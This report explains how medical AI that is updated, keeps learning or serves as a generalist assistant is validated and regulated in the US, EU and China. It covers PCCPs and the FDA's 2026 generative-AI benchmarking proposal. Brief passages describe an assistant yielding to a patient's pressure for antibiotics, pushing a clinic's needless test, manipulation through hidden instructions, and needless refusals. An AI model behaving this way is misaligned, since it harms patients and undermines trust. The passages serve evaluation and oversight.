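# Validation standards for generalist and continually learning medical AI

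## Medical AI that changes, and medical AI without one fixed task

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses patterns learned from data to help diagnose illness, predict its course or guide treatment. Before clinicians and patients rely on such a system, its developer has to validate it by gathering evidence that it does what its intended use requires, in the conditions where people will use it. The intended use is the manufacturer's statement of what a device does, which patients it is for and who should use it. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, warns that engineers also use "validation" for a step in training, when they tune a model's settings. For a medical device, validation concerns the product and its intended use.

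The usual method of validation suits a model that has one task and does not change after testing. Harvard Medical School's *Can Jack-Of-All-Trades AI Reshape Medicine?* describes most models in medicine as "narrow specialists", built for tasks such as looking for breast cancer on mammograms or lung disease on chest X-rays. The usual method suits two newer kinds of system poorly, and a system can belong to both. Some change after release, because someone updates them or because they keep learning in use. Others, called generalist medical AI, handle many tasks and kinds of input, including tasks they were not specifically trained for.

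### Validating a chest X-ray classifier

A classifier is a model that sorts each input into one of a few groups, here "pneumonia suspected" and "pneumonia not suspected". Its intended use might be to mark chest X-rays of adults in emergency departments so that a radiologist reads the marked ones first. This intended use determines much of the test in advance. The test images have to come from adults in emergency departments, because a good score on children's images would not show that the classifier works for those adults.

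The developer collects images and divides them by patient into a training set and a test set. During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) until the output matches the known diagnoses. The developer keeps the test images out of training because a model can learn quirks of its training images that are unrelated to pneumonia, and would then score well only on those images. Each test image also needs a correct reference diagnosis, since errors in the diagnoses make the score wrong. Three radiologists might read each image separately, using the patient's later scans and laboratory results, and vote where they disagree.

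Suppose the test set holds 1,000 images, 100 of them from patients with pneumonia. If the classifier marks 90 of those 100 as pneumonia, its sensitivity is 90%. If it leaves 810 of the 900 other images unmarked, its specificity is also 90%. It has then marked 180 images, half of them correctly. In a clinic where only 10 patients in 1,000 have pneumonia, the same sensitivity and specificity give 9 correct marks and 99 false ones, so only about 8% of the marks are correct.

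Whether 90% is enough depends on the use. The factors IMDRF lists include the seriousness of the condition, the chance that another step in care catches an error, and whether treatment follows from the output without a clinician in between. More misses are acceptable from a classifier that only changes the order in which radiologists read images than from one used to send patients home.

*AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026) recommends testing a model on data from institutions and patient populations unlike those used in development, and recording the cases in which it fails. The reason is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to test a model and the data it receives in use. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes shift between hospitals, where patients, equipment and procedures differ, from shift over time within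 one hospital. Testing at outside hospitals gives some evidence of how a model will perform at another hospital, but it cannot rule out a decline in performance over time.

All this concerns the model, but clinical evaluation, as IMDRF uses the term, covers the whole device together with its users and their routine. One way to begin is shadow deployment, in which the hospital runs the classifier on live cases but hides its outputs from the staff giving care.

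Finally, the developer freezes the parameters and releases the model under a version number. The model is now locked, meaning its parameters do not change during use, and the evidence applies to that version. According to *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI*, traditional device regulation assumes that a developer can establish safety and effectiveness at a fixed moment and that performance then stays stable.

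Even for a locked model, the second half of that assumption can fail. If a new virus changes how pneumonia looks on X-rays, or the hospital buys new X-ray machines, sensitivity can fall even though the model's parameters haven't changed. Drift is a change in a deployed system's performance over time, whether the data or the system changed.

### Ways a system can change

The most orderly kind of change is periodic retraining. The developer collects new images, trains the model further, tests the result and releases it as version 2, which stays locked until version 3. Each version can go through the tests described above, but the evidence for version 1 does not cover later versions.

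The developer therefore has to compare versions, usually with a non-inferiority test. Before the test, the developer sets a margin, which is the largest loss of performance at which the new version still counts as no worse than the old one. If the margin is 2 percentage points of sensitivity, version 2 passes only if the test data make a larger loss implausible. In a small test, version 2 can fail even when it scores the same as version 1, because the result is too uncertain to rule out a larger loss. Version 2 can also pass with a loss of one point, and a series of such losses can add up to a slow decline known as bio-creep.

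Retraining can also cause forgetting, in which a model loses an old ability through new training. If the new images all come from portable machines in intensive care, version 2 may improve on those but get worse on ordinary standing X-rays. A test set made only of new images would not reveal the loss.

Retraining can produce more than one new version of a device. Hellmeier and colleagues propose that manufacturers fine-tune a device (train it a little further) on each hospital's own data, and repeat validation there on a schedule, after safety events, and when monitoring shows a shift. This directly addresses differences between hospitals, but two hospitals may then own the same product and run different models, so a result from one can't be assumed to hold at the other. The approach also works only where confirmed diagnoses are easy to obtain, since every round of testing needs them.

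A continuously learning model has no separate releases. Its parameters change during use in response to new data, so the model on the ward in June is not the one tested in May. A developer can still test the model's update rule and set limits outside which it must stop, but there is no finished version to certify. Feedback is a further problem, which IMDRF asks manufacturers to minimize. If the classifier wrongly marks an image as pneumonia, the radiologist may be swayed by the mark and write "pneumonia" in the report. If that report then becomes training data, the model is trained to treat its own mistake as the correct answer.

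Such systems are still mostly a prospect in regulated medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2024 briefing for its advisers, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices*, stated that the agency had not yet authorized any device with an unlocked model. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* reports that China's regulator does not allow any learning during use. Some regulators do, however, let a manufacturer agree on periodic updates with them beforehand in a predetermined change control plan.

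With both retraining and continuous learning, the manufacturer at least chooses the method. It has less control when its device uses another company's foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The supplier may replace that model with a newer one for reasons unrelated to medicine, and the device's answers can change overnight even though the manufacturer has not changed its own code. The FDA compares this to older off-the-shelf software, where the manufacturer gives up control of the component's life cycle but remains responsible for the device. A contract that guarantees notice of updates, or continued access to a specific dated version, gives the manufacturer time to test.

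A medical AI system's behavior can change while its parameters stay the same. Systems built on language models work from a prompt, which is the instructions and questions given to the model. Many also retrieve documents from a library and add them to the prompt, and some keep a memory of earlier conversations. If a hospital replaces the antibiotic guideline in the library, the system's dosing advice can change the same afternoon without any retraining. Memory can make the advice differ between two doctors on the same day. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, observe that such techniques blur the line between development and deployment. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's account of an FDA discussion paper, adds other components to this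 list, namely guardrails (filters on what goes in and comes out), the user interface and the logic that coordinates the parts. A version number therefore has to cover the whole configuration, not only the model's parameters.

### Systems without one fixed task

The emergency department might also have a generalist assistant built on a large language model, a foundation model that generates text. A doctor could give it the same chest X-ray, along with laboratory results and a typed question. The assistant could draft the radiology report, summarize the patient's record, suggest diagnoses, explain the findings to the patient and order a follow-up scan.

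Unlike the classifier, which takes one kind of image, the assistant accepts anything a person can type or upload. The FDA considers it unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input, so developers have to choose which ones to test. Xian and colleagues suggest writing down the situations that matter most for a task and testing those. Their example for a pharmacy chatbot includes typing errors, partly missing patient information, drug interactions, requests for prescription drugs that it must refuse, and questions about drugs that do not exist. Such a list makes testing manageable, but how the system handles situations left off the list remains unknown.

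A generalist model needs a separate score for each task. An assistant may write excellent summaries but miss small fractures, and an average of the two scores would hide that weakness. *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) argues for comparing a generalist with a strong specialist model, or with standard care, on each clinically relevant task, using criteria fixed beforehand. For pneumonia, that would mean comparing the assistant with the X-ray classifier.

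The harder problem is that the tasks may have no firm boundary. The FDA gives the example of an app that lists reported interactions between a herb and a drug. A generative version meant for the same purpose might also recommend a different combination. It would then be directing treatment, a use its maker had gathered no evidence for.

Free text is also hard to grade. "Pneumonia in the right lower lobe" and "consolidation at the right base, probably infection" can describe the same finding, while adding "no" to either reverses its meaning. A count of matching words would score the first pair too low and a phrase paired with its negation too high. Evaluators instead use written criteria, such as whether the report gives the correct side and mentions the fluid around the lung, and have clinicians or a second AI model, called an AI judge, apply them.

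The assistant can give different answers to the same question. A language model generates text piece by piece. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Drawing "likely" instead of "unlikely" early on can change the rest of the answer. The FDA's glossary defines a locked model as one that does not change with use and that gives the same output for the same input. Freezing the classifier's parameters normally ensures both, but the assistant's answers can vary even when its parameters are frozen. Running each test case only once therefore gives weak evidence. If the assistant gives a dangerous answer to some question one time in twenty, a single run will miss it 95% of the time, and ten runs will still miss it about 60% of the time.

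Some assistants, often called agents, act through other software, and evaluators have to check their steps as well as the outcome. An agent might look up a patient, read the last scan, check kidney function and order a new scan with contrast dye. The order can look sensible even if it is based on another patient's kidney results. The chance of an error also grows with the number of steps. If each of ten steps succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, all ten succeed only about 82% of the time.

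### Five properties to test

Reproducibility means that the same version gives clinically equivalent output for the same case on repeated runs, and that others can repeat the evaluation. An assistant that recommends antibiotics for a patient on one run and advises waiting on the next is not reproducible, even if both answers read well. For the locked classifier, reproducibility mostly requires keeping the version and the test images. For an updated model, someone must also keep the withdrawn versions. For the assistant, evaluators must run each case repeatedly and judge which differences in wording would change care.

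A system is robust if its performance holds when inputs or conditions change in ways that should not matter clinically. For example, a misspelled drug name should not change the advice about the drug. Tests of the classifier vary the scanner, contrast or cropping of an image, and an updated model has to pass them again because retraining can make it less robust. Tests of the assistant also vary the wording of a question, the irrelevant details included and the length of the conversation.

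A medical AI system is fair if it works equally well for different groups of patients with the same medical need. Average performance can hide unfairness. If 80% of the pneumonia patients in a test are men, a classifier with a sensitivity of 92.5% in men and 80% in women still reaches 90% overall. For a locked classifier, evaluators compare error rates between groups. For an updated model, they check whether performance worsened for any group while the average improved. For a generalist assistant, they also check whether the advice differs when only the patient's sex, age or language changes.

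Safety is whether a system avoids causing harm, above all when it is wrong or faces a case it cannot handle. If a patient asks the assistant for an indigestion remedy and mentions pain spreading down the left arm, the assistant needs to say that this may be a heart attack. The classifier can cause harm only through a wrong mark and how staff respond to it, but an update can introduce dangerous errors that staff have not learned to expect. The assistant can also give harmful advice, miss an emergency outside the topic of the question, or carry out a wrong action itself.

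Alignment is whether a system keeps to the patient's interest and its intended use when users, instructions or training rewards favor something else. For example, a patient with a cold may press an assistant for antibiotics until it agrees. A system can be safe in the narrow sense and still misaligned, as when an assistant follows a clinic's instruction to promote a harmless but needless blood test. Alignment is rarely a concern while a locked classifier is in use, because nobody can argue with it. In an updated model, alignment depends on what the new training rewarded, such as users' approval of agreeable answers. With a generalist assistant, alignment problems can arise in any conversation.

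## What regulators ask of models that change after approval

A manufacturer that changes an authorized device usually has to apply to the regulator again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that retrains its model every few months could therefore have to apply for every version. To avoid this, it can include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in its first application, describing future changes and the tests each must pass. Once the regulator authorizes the plan with the device, the manufacturer can release those changes without applying again.

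The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in a 2019 discussion paper on machine learning software, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. The agency published draft guidance in 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), on December 4, 2024. It reissued the guidance on August 18, 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The reissued version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), still divides a plan into three parts: a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

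The guidance consists of recommendations, but an authorized plan binds the manufacturer. A device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can seize it or go to court.

### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the manufacturer expects afterwards. The FDA wants a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. They can concern performance (retraining on new data of the same kind), inputs (a new make of scanner) or, in some cases, use in a particular group within the device's existing patient population. In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, software checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes so that radiologists can read the suspicious images first. Its plan covers retraining to raise sensitivity and extending the software to more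 X-ray machines.

The modification protocol, the longest part, covers data, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of updates. The manufacturer has to explain how it will keep test data away from those developing the model, which the FDA calls sequestration. Test cases should represent the intended patients and settings, and should generally come from several sites that supplied no training data. The protocol should also explain how newer cases will supplement or replace older ones. Reusing a test set can also bias the results, though this is less obvious. If a developer tries ten candidate versions on the same 1,000 images and releases the best, part of that version's lead is due to chance. The FDA asks how the manufacturer will prevent such bias, but sets no limit on reuse.

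The manufacturer proposes acceptance criteria in advance, and the FDA, which sets no general pass mark, asks for the clinical reasoning behind them. In another of the agency's examples, intensive care software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. A retrained version must produce significantly fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's.

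Comparing each update with the original device guards against bio-creep, the accumulation of small losses over successive updates. Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points and every update loses 1.5 points of sensitivity. If the manufacturer compares each version only with the one before, every update can pass a large enough test, yet sensitivity falls by 6 points after four updates. If the manufacturer compares each version with the original, the second update fails because the total loss is 3 points. The FDA recommends comparing each update with both the original and the previous version.

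If a change fails its criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change, but it may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. According to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), the final text clarified that only an "unresolvable failure" blocks a release. A corrupted batch of test images would be a fair reason to repeat a test. But repeating tests also gives an unacceptable version more chances to pass. If it has a 5% chance of passing each time, three attempts on fresh data raise its chance of passing at least once to about 14%. The guidance does not limit the number of attempts.

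For subgroups, the FDA mostly asks which high-risk groups the manufacturer will test and how it will detect a decline in one of them after release. The agency does not call for a separate margin for each group, so a new version could improve overall but get worse for women unless the manufacturer or the FDA's reviewer adds such a limit. Some manufacturers do add one. For example, the plan for Fibresolve, a device for diagnosing a lung-scarring disease, included a check that subgroups did no worse than under the previous version, according to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*.

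The label should state that the device uses machine learning and has a plan for updates, which may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the label should give the current performance and describe the change and the data behind it. The FDA also asks whether users can read the new label before installing an update, and whether they can decline it. On rollback, it asks only whether the manufacturer has criteria or a plan for returning devices to an earlier version, "if applicable". A hospital that finds that the new version misses cases may therefore have no assured way to return to the old one.

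The impact assessment compares the device with each change to the unmodified version and weighs the benefits and risks, including unintended bias. It also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. A reviewer of the feeding-tube software could find, for example, that retraining raises sensitivity on the old X-ray machines but reduces it on the newly added ones, even though each change looked harmless when tested alone.

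### Changes outside a plan

A plan cannot change a device's intended use, and the FDA allows few changes to the indications for use (the conditions and patients the device is for) because it considers most of them too hard to assess in advance. In one FDA example, the maker of the feeding-tube software uses the same images to train a model that detects a collapsed lung with the same sensitivity and specificity. The manufacturer still needs a new application because the plan did not mention collapsed lungs. In another, a skin-lesion program can move to more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications, but not to a thermal camera. It also cannot go directly to patients, because the FDA authorized it for primary care clinicians.

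The plan may not cover an unexpected improvement. If the maker of the intensive care alarm retrains its model and finds that the new version can predict instability before it begins, it has to apply again to claim this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. The plan also stops covering a planned change if the manufacturer departs from the protocol, for instance by using a different reference standard from the one it promised.

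### Automatic and site-specific updates

The FDA treats changes that software makes by itself as continuous learning, and it will consider plans that include them. It suggests that manufacturers set limits on how far such updates can go and discuss them with the agency before applying. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that such individual advice may be inconsistent across manufacturers. The guidance also leaves open how to test a model that changes daily, which would need a test before each change took effect. Software could run that test, but a fixed test set would soon lose its value through reuse, and new cases with confirmed diagnoses may not arrive quickly enough to replace it.

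For updates that differ between sites, the manufacturer must state in its plan which local conditions justify a change, and the label must reflect the version each site has. In the FDA's example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for patients with a particular disorder. It checks the new version against patient outcomes and adverse events, then installs it only at the sites concerned. This is close to the hospital-by-hospital retraining that Hellmeier and colleagues propose, except that the tests are agreed in advance.

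As of its 2024 briefing, the FDA had authorized no continuously learning devices, and it is unclear whether it has authorized any since. The guidance created a way to authorize such devices but gave no example of one authorized that way.

### The European Union

Two European laws apply to updates. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a significant change can trigger a new conformity assessment, the check a device must pass before sale. For most AI devices, this involves a notified body, an independent organization that governments designate for the task. The AI Act of 2024 uses the term "substantial modification" for a change that the provider did not plan in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. For high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale, the Act explicitly excludes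 changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the initial assessment.

The exception does not extend to the device law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cost and paperwork of reassessment often lead manufacturers to sell devices with a static model. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding change control plans to the Medical Device Regulation, which would bring the two laws closer together. The proposal was still under negotiation in late August 2026.

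The AI Act's timetable has also changed. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that legislators adopted in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to August 2, 2028 for AI in medical devices. The new date is December 2, 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as those that prioritize emergency calls. The Commission had wanted most of these duties not to apply directly to medical devices. Legislators kept the devices covered but allowed the Commission to adopt rules, due by August 2, 2027, that limit duties where the device law already gives equivalent protection. In practice, whether an updated medical model needs a new assessment will depend on the device law until 2028.

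Neither law gives much help with the testing itself. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* (Atmaca, Ul Islam and colleagues, 2026) collects 76 standards and guidance documents, and lists the lack of guidance on continuous validation of adaptive algorithms among the problems that device regulation does not resolve.

Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, explain that a device company that gives another company's foundation model a medical purpose takes on the duties of a high-risk provider. The model's supplier must give the device company the necessary documentation. If a supplier outside the EU fails to do so, the device company must still meet all of these duties and may be unable to make the supplier cooperate. Khan and Saeed recommend making the documents a condition of purchase.

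### China

China's National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) bars learning during use, and a manufacturer must make a new submission for an update that changes performance by a statistically significant amount. In its reviews, the NMPA asks for error rates, evidence of repeatability and robustness, and an analysis of how performance varies with factors such as equipment and type of disease, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*.

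The trigger for submission is weak. A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large, and that depends on the number of test cases as well as the size of the difference. Suppose the pneumonia classifier's developer tests the old and new versions on separate sets of images. With 30,000 pneumonia cases in each set, a rise in sensitivity from 90% to 90.5% is significant (p is about 0.04), although the new version finds only one more pneumonia in every 200 cases. With 100 cases in each set, a fall from 90% to 82% is not significant (p is about 0.10), although missed cases rise from 10 to 18. The rule would require the developer to submit the first update but not the second. It also gives a manufacturer that wants to avoid review a reason to run a small test.

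Running both versions on the same images would make the comparison more sensitive, but the outcome would still depend on the size of the test set. A non-inferiority margin of 2 points sorts both cases correctly. The first update passes, and the second fails because 100 cases per version cannot exclude a loss of as much as 18 points. An advantage of the Chinese rule is that nobody has to decide how much loss is acceptable. It also brings large improvements to the regulator's attention, which can matter if doctors start to rely on the device more. Requiring a minimum test set size would partly address the rule's dependence on sample size.

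### How many devices have plans, and what manufacturers disclose

Few AI devices authorized in the US have a plan for changes after authorization. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 authorized in 2024 (16.7%) had one, 15 of them in radiology. IntuitionLabs, a vendor, cites an academic review that found 33 devices with plans from 1995 through 2024, which would mean most were authorized in 2024. It also cites a Congressional Research Service figure of about 1,450 AI devices authorized by June 2026.

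Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who studied the use of plans, call the low uptake a "missed opportunity" to improve devices (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). One possible reason, raised by Ropes & Gray, is that a plan requires a lot of work at the start, with no certainty that updates will reach users sooner. Another is that a manufacturer cannot add a first plan through the special 510(k), a shorter application for changes to its own device, although it can use that route to amend an existing plan.

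The FDA recommends that the public summary of a device with a plan describe the planned changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what performance they must reach. These summaries often lack detail. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) audited summaries of AI devices from 2021 to 2025 against FUTURE-AI, a 2025 international consensus guideline with six principles for trustworthy medical AI. They retrieved 1,105 summaries, searched them for keywords, then read the passages they found. They excluded 586 summaries that contained no relevant evidence and calculated their percentages from the remaining 519. This exclusion makes disclosure look better than it was, so the last column of the table gives the same counts as a share of all 1,105.

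| FUTURE-AI principle | Examples of what counted as evidence | Summaries | Share of 519 | Share of 1,105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Stress tests, handling of noise or missing data, varied image acquisition | 299 | 57.6% | 27.1% |
| Universality | Validation at several institutions or on external data | 174 | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Usability | Usability tests, clinician feedback, fit with clinical routine | 136 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
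| Fairness | Subgroup analysis, steps against bias | 130 | 25.0% | 11.8% |
| Traceability | Origin of data and model, logs, continuous evaluation | 43 | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Explainability | Highlighted image regions, the weight of each input | 18 | 3.5% | 1.6% |

No summary had evidence for all six principles, and 128 of the 519 included summaries had evidence for none. Counting the excluded summaries, 714 of 1,105 (65%) had none. The share of included summaries with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, while the share with evidence on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. The share covering at least three principles showed no clear trend.

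For models that change, the low figure for traceability is the most troubling, because a hospital needs that information to know which version it has and how that version came about. The audit covers only public information, though, and manufacturers may have given the FDA much more in confidence. A yes-or-no score is also a poor measure of the quality of the evidence. The figures therefore show that a hospital often cannot check the devices for itself, but not that the devices are unsafe or that the FDA reviewed them poorly.

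### Whether a plan can cover the unforeseen

The main criticism of plans is that they cover only changes the manufacturer can foresee when it applies. Freyer and colleagues argue that this is often impossible for innovative devices. They say plans leave out, for example, diagnostic models that keep learning from new data and agents that search a changing database. They see a basic conflict between rules written for finished devices and systems meant to evolve. They add that, in the US experience, a plan gives only as much flexibility as the regulator will accept.

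*Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues that these plans let manufacturers improve models with data from actual use while keeping the changes under control. The FDA insists that plans specify the changes because it cannot judge the safety of a change that nobody has described. A manufacturer can amend its plan through a new application, and the FDA then focuses its review on what is new.

The reply is convincing for retraining. A plan can state that a drop in performance will trigger retraining and a set of tests, even if nobody knows in advance what will cause the drop. The reply is much less convincing for new abilities, as the alarm that learned to predict instability shows, or for a device built on a supplier's foundation model. The manufacturer can describe the tests a replacement model must pass, but not how the supplier will train that model or what else it will be able to do.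 *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that a 2026 FDA discussion paper on generative devices suggests manufacturers could rerun benchmark tests after a modification.

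## The FDA's 2026 proposal for testing generative medical devices

The FDA published the discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on August 18, 2026. The agency defines generative AI as models that imitate the data they learned from to produce new content, such as text, images, audio or video (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

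The FDA published its proposal as a discussion paper, not as guidance or draft guidance. It states that the paper changes no policy and sets no expectations for the evidence in future applications, so a manufacturer applying now can't rely on any of the proposals below. The agency also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. It asked 26 questions and took comments until October 19. According to the law firm Covington's analysis, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), many companies had expected draft guidance. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years, because the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on machine learning led to key guidance only years later.

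### Examining a device like a doctor

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to testing devices that accept open-ended questions, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by a consultancy that helps manufacturers through FDA review. The approach draws on how doctors are assessed. They pass exams, practice under supervision, receive a license and face reassessment later, without being tested on every patient they might meet. A device would first undergo standardized tests, which the FDA calls benchmarking. Its manufacturer would then check it under more realistic conditions, called clinical confirmation, and monitor it after release.

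The FDA cites three academic sources for the idea: a 2026 article by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum*, a 2026 licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA*, and a 2025 article by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*.

One objection is that success on a sample of tasks implies less about a model's other abilities than about a trained doctor's. Examiners can assume that a doctor who can adjust insulin for a patient with kidney failure will almost certainly understand that a patient who "came off" a drug no longer takes it. A language model that can do the first may still fail at the second. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) notes that an early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the US medical licensing exam in 2023. However, that exam is meant for people who have also trained on hospital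 wards. A model's mistakes also spread further than a doctor's, because every hospital using the same version has the same weaknesses.

However, a developer can test a device on 10,000 cases, repeat each one five times in different words, and do it all again after an update, which no person could sit through. Examiners can therefore directly test much of what they would have to infer about a doctor. The objection is thus a reason to make the exam much broader and to count a pass only toward the kinds of task it includes.

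The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device manufacturers and foundation model providers, reaches a similar conclusion. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) opposes broad claims of "competency" and calls for task-specific tests that identify where a system is and isn't reliable.

### Two axes of risk

The amount of testing would depend on risk, which the FDA would judge separately for each function of a device, along two axes. The first is what the function does, ranging from giving information without directing anyone (a cardiovascular risk score, for example) to directing the user's action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting autonomously. The second is the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, ranging from limited to severe. Three of the FDA's examples, as Innolitics reports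 them, fall on the axes roughly as follows.

| Function | What it does | Consequence of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Directs the user's action | Limited |
| Advises whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain | Directs the user's action | Severe |
| Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a clinician | Acts autonomously | Less severe than for a device that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

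Advice on poison ivy and advice on chest pain are both only information, but a mistake about chest pain could kill someone. Chest pain advice and autonomous strep prescribing are each higher on one axis, so the axes don't show which needs more evidence. Covington points out that the FDA has not said how much evidence each region of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing device risk classes.

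Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. Independence can stand in for probability because fewer people are able to catch an autonomous device's errors. The substitute is rough because the error rates of two equally independent devices can differ a hundredfold, and only testing can reveal that difference.

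In the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a conversational system's advice less directive. The agency would also look at whole conversations, because a system can begin with general information and end by telling the user what to do. It is considering whether to treat functions for patients as riskier than those for clinicians, since patients are less able to check an answer.

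The Chamber objects to any presumption that patient-facing tools carry higher risk. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a later appointment with one that recommends changing a medication immediately. The distinction is sound, and the second example shows why the FDA is concerned, because a patient who gets dosing advice at home at night often has no one to review it. The Chamber also warns that sharp boundaries on the grid would encourage manufacturers to design products around them, and it asks for worked examples.

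### Ten elements of benchmarking

The FDA lists ten elements and would choose among them according to a device's intended use and risk.

| Group | Element | What the tests probe |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing and escalating emergencies | How quickly the device urges care as a case develops, false reassurance, escalating too little or too much |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Attempts to trick or emotionally manipulate the device, hidden instructions in its input, drift over a long conversation, needless refusals |
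| Safety | Calibration and deferral | False confidence where information is disputed or outdated, deferring to a clinician |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions, special populations |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analyzing information | Follow-up questions, completeness of the possible diagnoses, settling on one too early |
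| Clinical proficiency | Calculation and measurement | Doses based on weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Fit with the user's health literacy, empathy, coercive language, users' tendency to trust the device too readily |
| Generalizability | Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs, rewording, the order of inputs, long conversations |
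| Generalizability | Subgroup performance | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, literacy levels |
| Agents | Agentic competence | Planning within safe limits, noticing errors in tools, human checks before irreversible steps |

Two of the safety elements penalize excessive caution as well as recklessness. Suppose 1,000 people describe chest discomfort to a device and 50 of them have an emergency. If the device sends everyone to hospital, it catches all 50 emergencies but also sends 950 people there needlessly.

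The elements cover most of what reproducibility, robustness, fairness and safety require, but only part of what alignment requires. Tests of scope would show whether a user can get a device to act outside its intended scope. No element directly addresses a device whose own instructions favor someone other than the patient.

Whichever elements apply, the manufacturer would have to test the finished device in the configuration it will sell. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, results for the foundation model alone would rarely be enough, because the device's other components also affect its answers. A hospital can therefore learn little about a product from its foundation model's high score on a medical exam.

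Manufacturers would set their methods and pass marks in advance. The people grading the answers should be independent of both the device's manufacturer and the foundation model's developer. The FDA would expect the same independence of an AI judge, which implies that the agency might accept one.

The questions in a public test may have been in a foundation model's training data, a problem called contamination. A public test can also become saturated, meaning that nearly every model scores so high that the test no longer separates good models from bad ones. Its cases may not resemble real patients, either. One remedy the FDA raises is for independent organizations to keep test sets that manufacturers cannot see.

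Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. Before either begins, a statement of what the device must do should set the pass marks, but she finds that the FDA does not discuss how to write one for a device whose outputs vary. If nobody has specified what makes a good answer to an unexpected question, a panel of graders has to decide case by case.

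### Confirmation with real or simulated patients

The FDA describes five forms of clinical confirmation and would not require a prospective study of every device. Innolitics lists the five forms in order of increasing rigor and patient exposure.

In a retrospective evaluation, the manufacturer runs the device on inputs from past patients, adding synthetic cases where data are scarce. In shadow deployment, the manufacturer runs it on live cases but hides the output. Both methods suit a device that drafts a report from a scan. They suit a chatbot less well, because a patient's next message depends on the chatbot's last answer. In shadow deployment, the patient never sees that answer and can't reply to it, while in a retrospective evaluation, the patient's recorded messages are replies to someone else.

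Standardized patient interactions avoid this problem. Trained actors play patients and respond to what the device tells them, so evaluators can see whether it asks about the pain in the left arm. However, actors follow a script and may describe symptoms more clearly than a frightened person would. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the device's output on real cases, sometimes without knowing its source. A prospective study, in some cases a randomized trial, follows the device in planned use and can measure patient outcomes.

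All five need a comparator, and open-ended questions often have no single correct answer. The FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a qualified panel or with a median clinician in practice, and the result can depend on which is chosen. Suppose a panel agrees on the best advice for 200 cases, and the device matches it in 170 while the median clinician matches it in 160. The device beats the median clinician but departs from the panel's advice in 30 cases. If six of those were emergencies that the median clinician would have caught, the device's higher total is misleading.

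According to Wilson Sonsini, the FDA also asks whether to test the clinician and device as a team, and whether to compare the device with the care patients would otherwise get, which might be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. Comparing it with that care could justify a weaker device in places with few doctors, so its intended use would have to be limited to such places.

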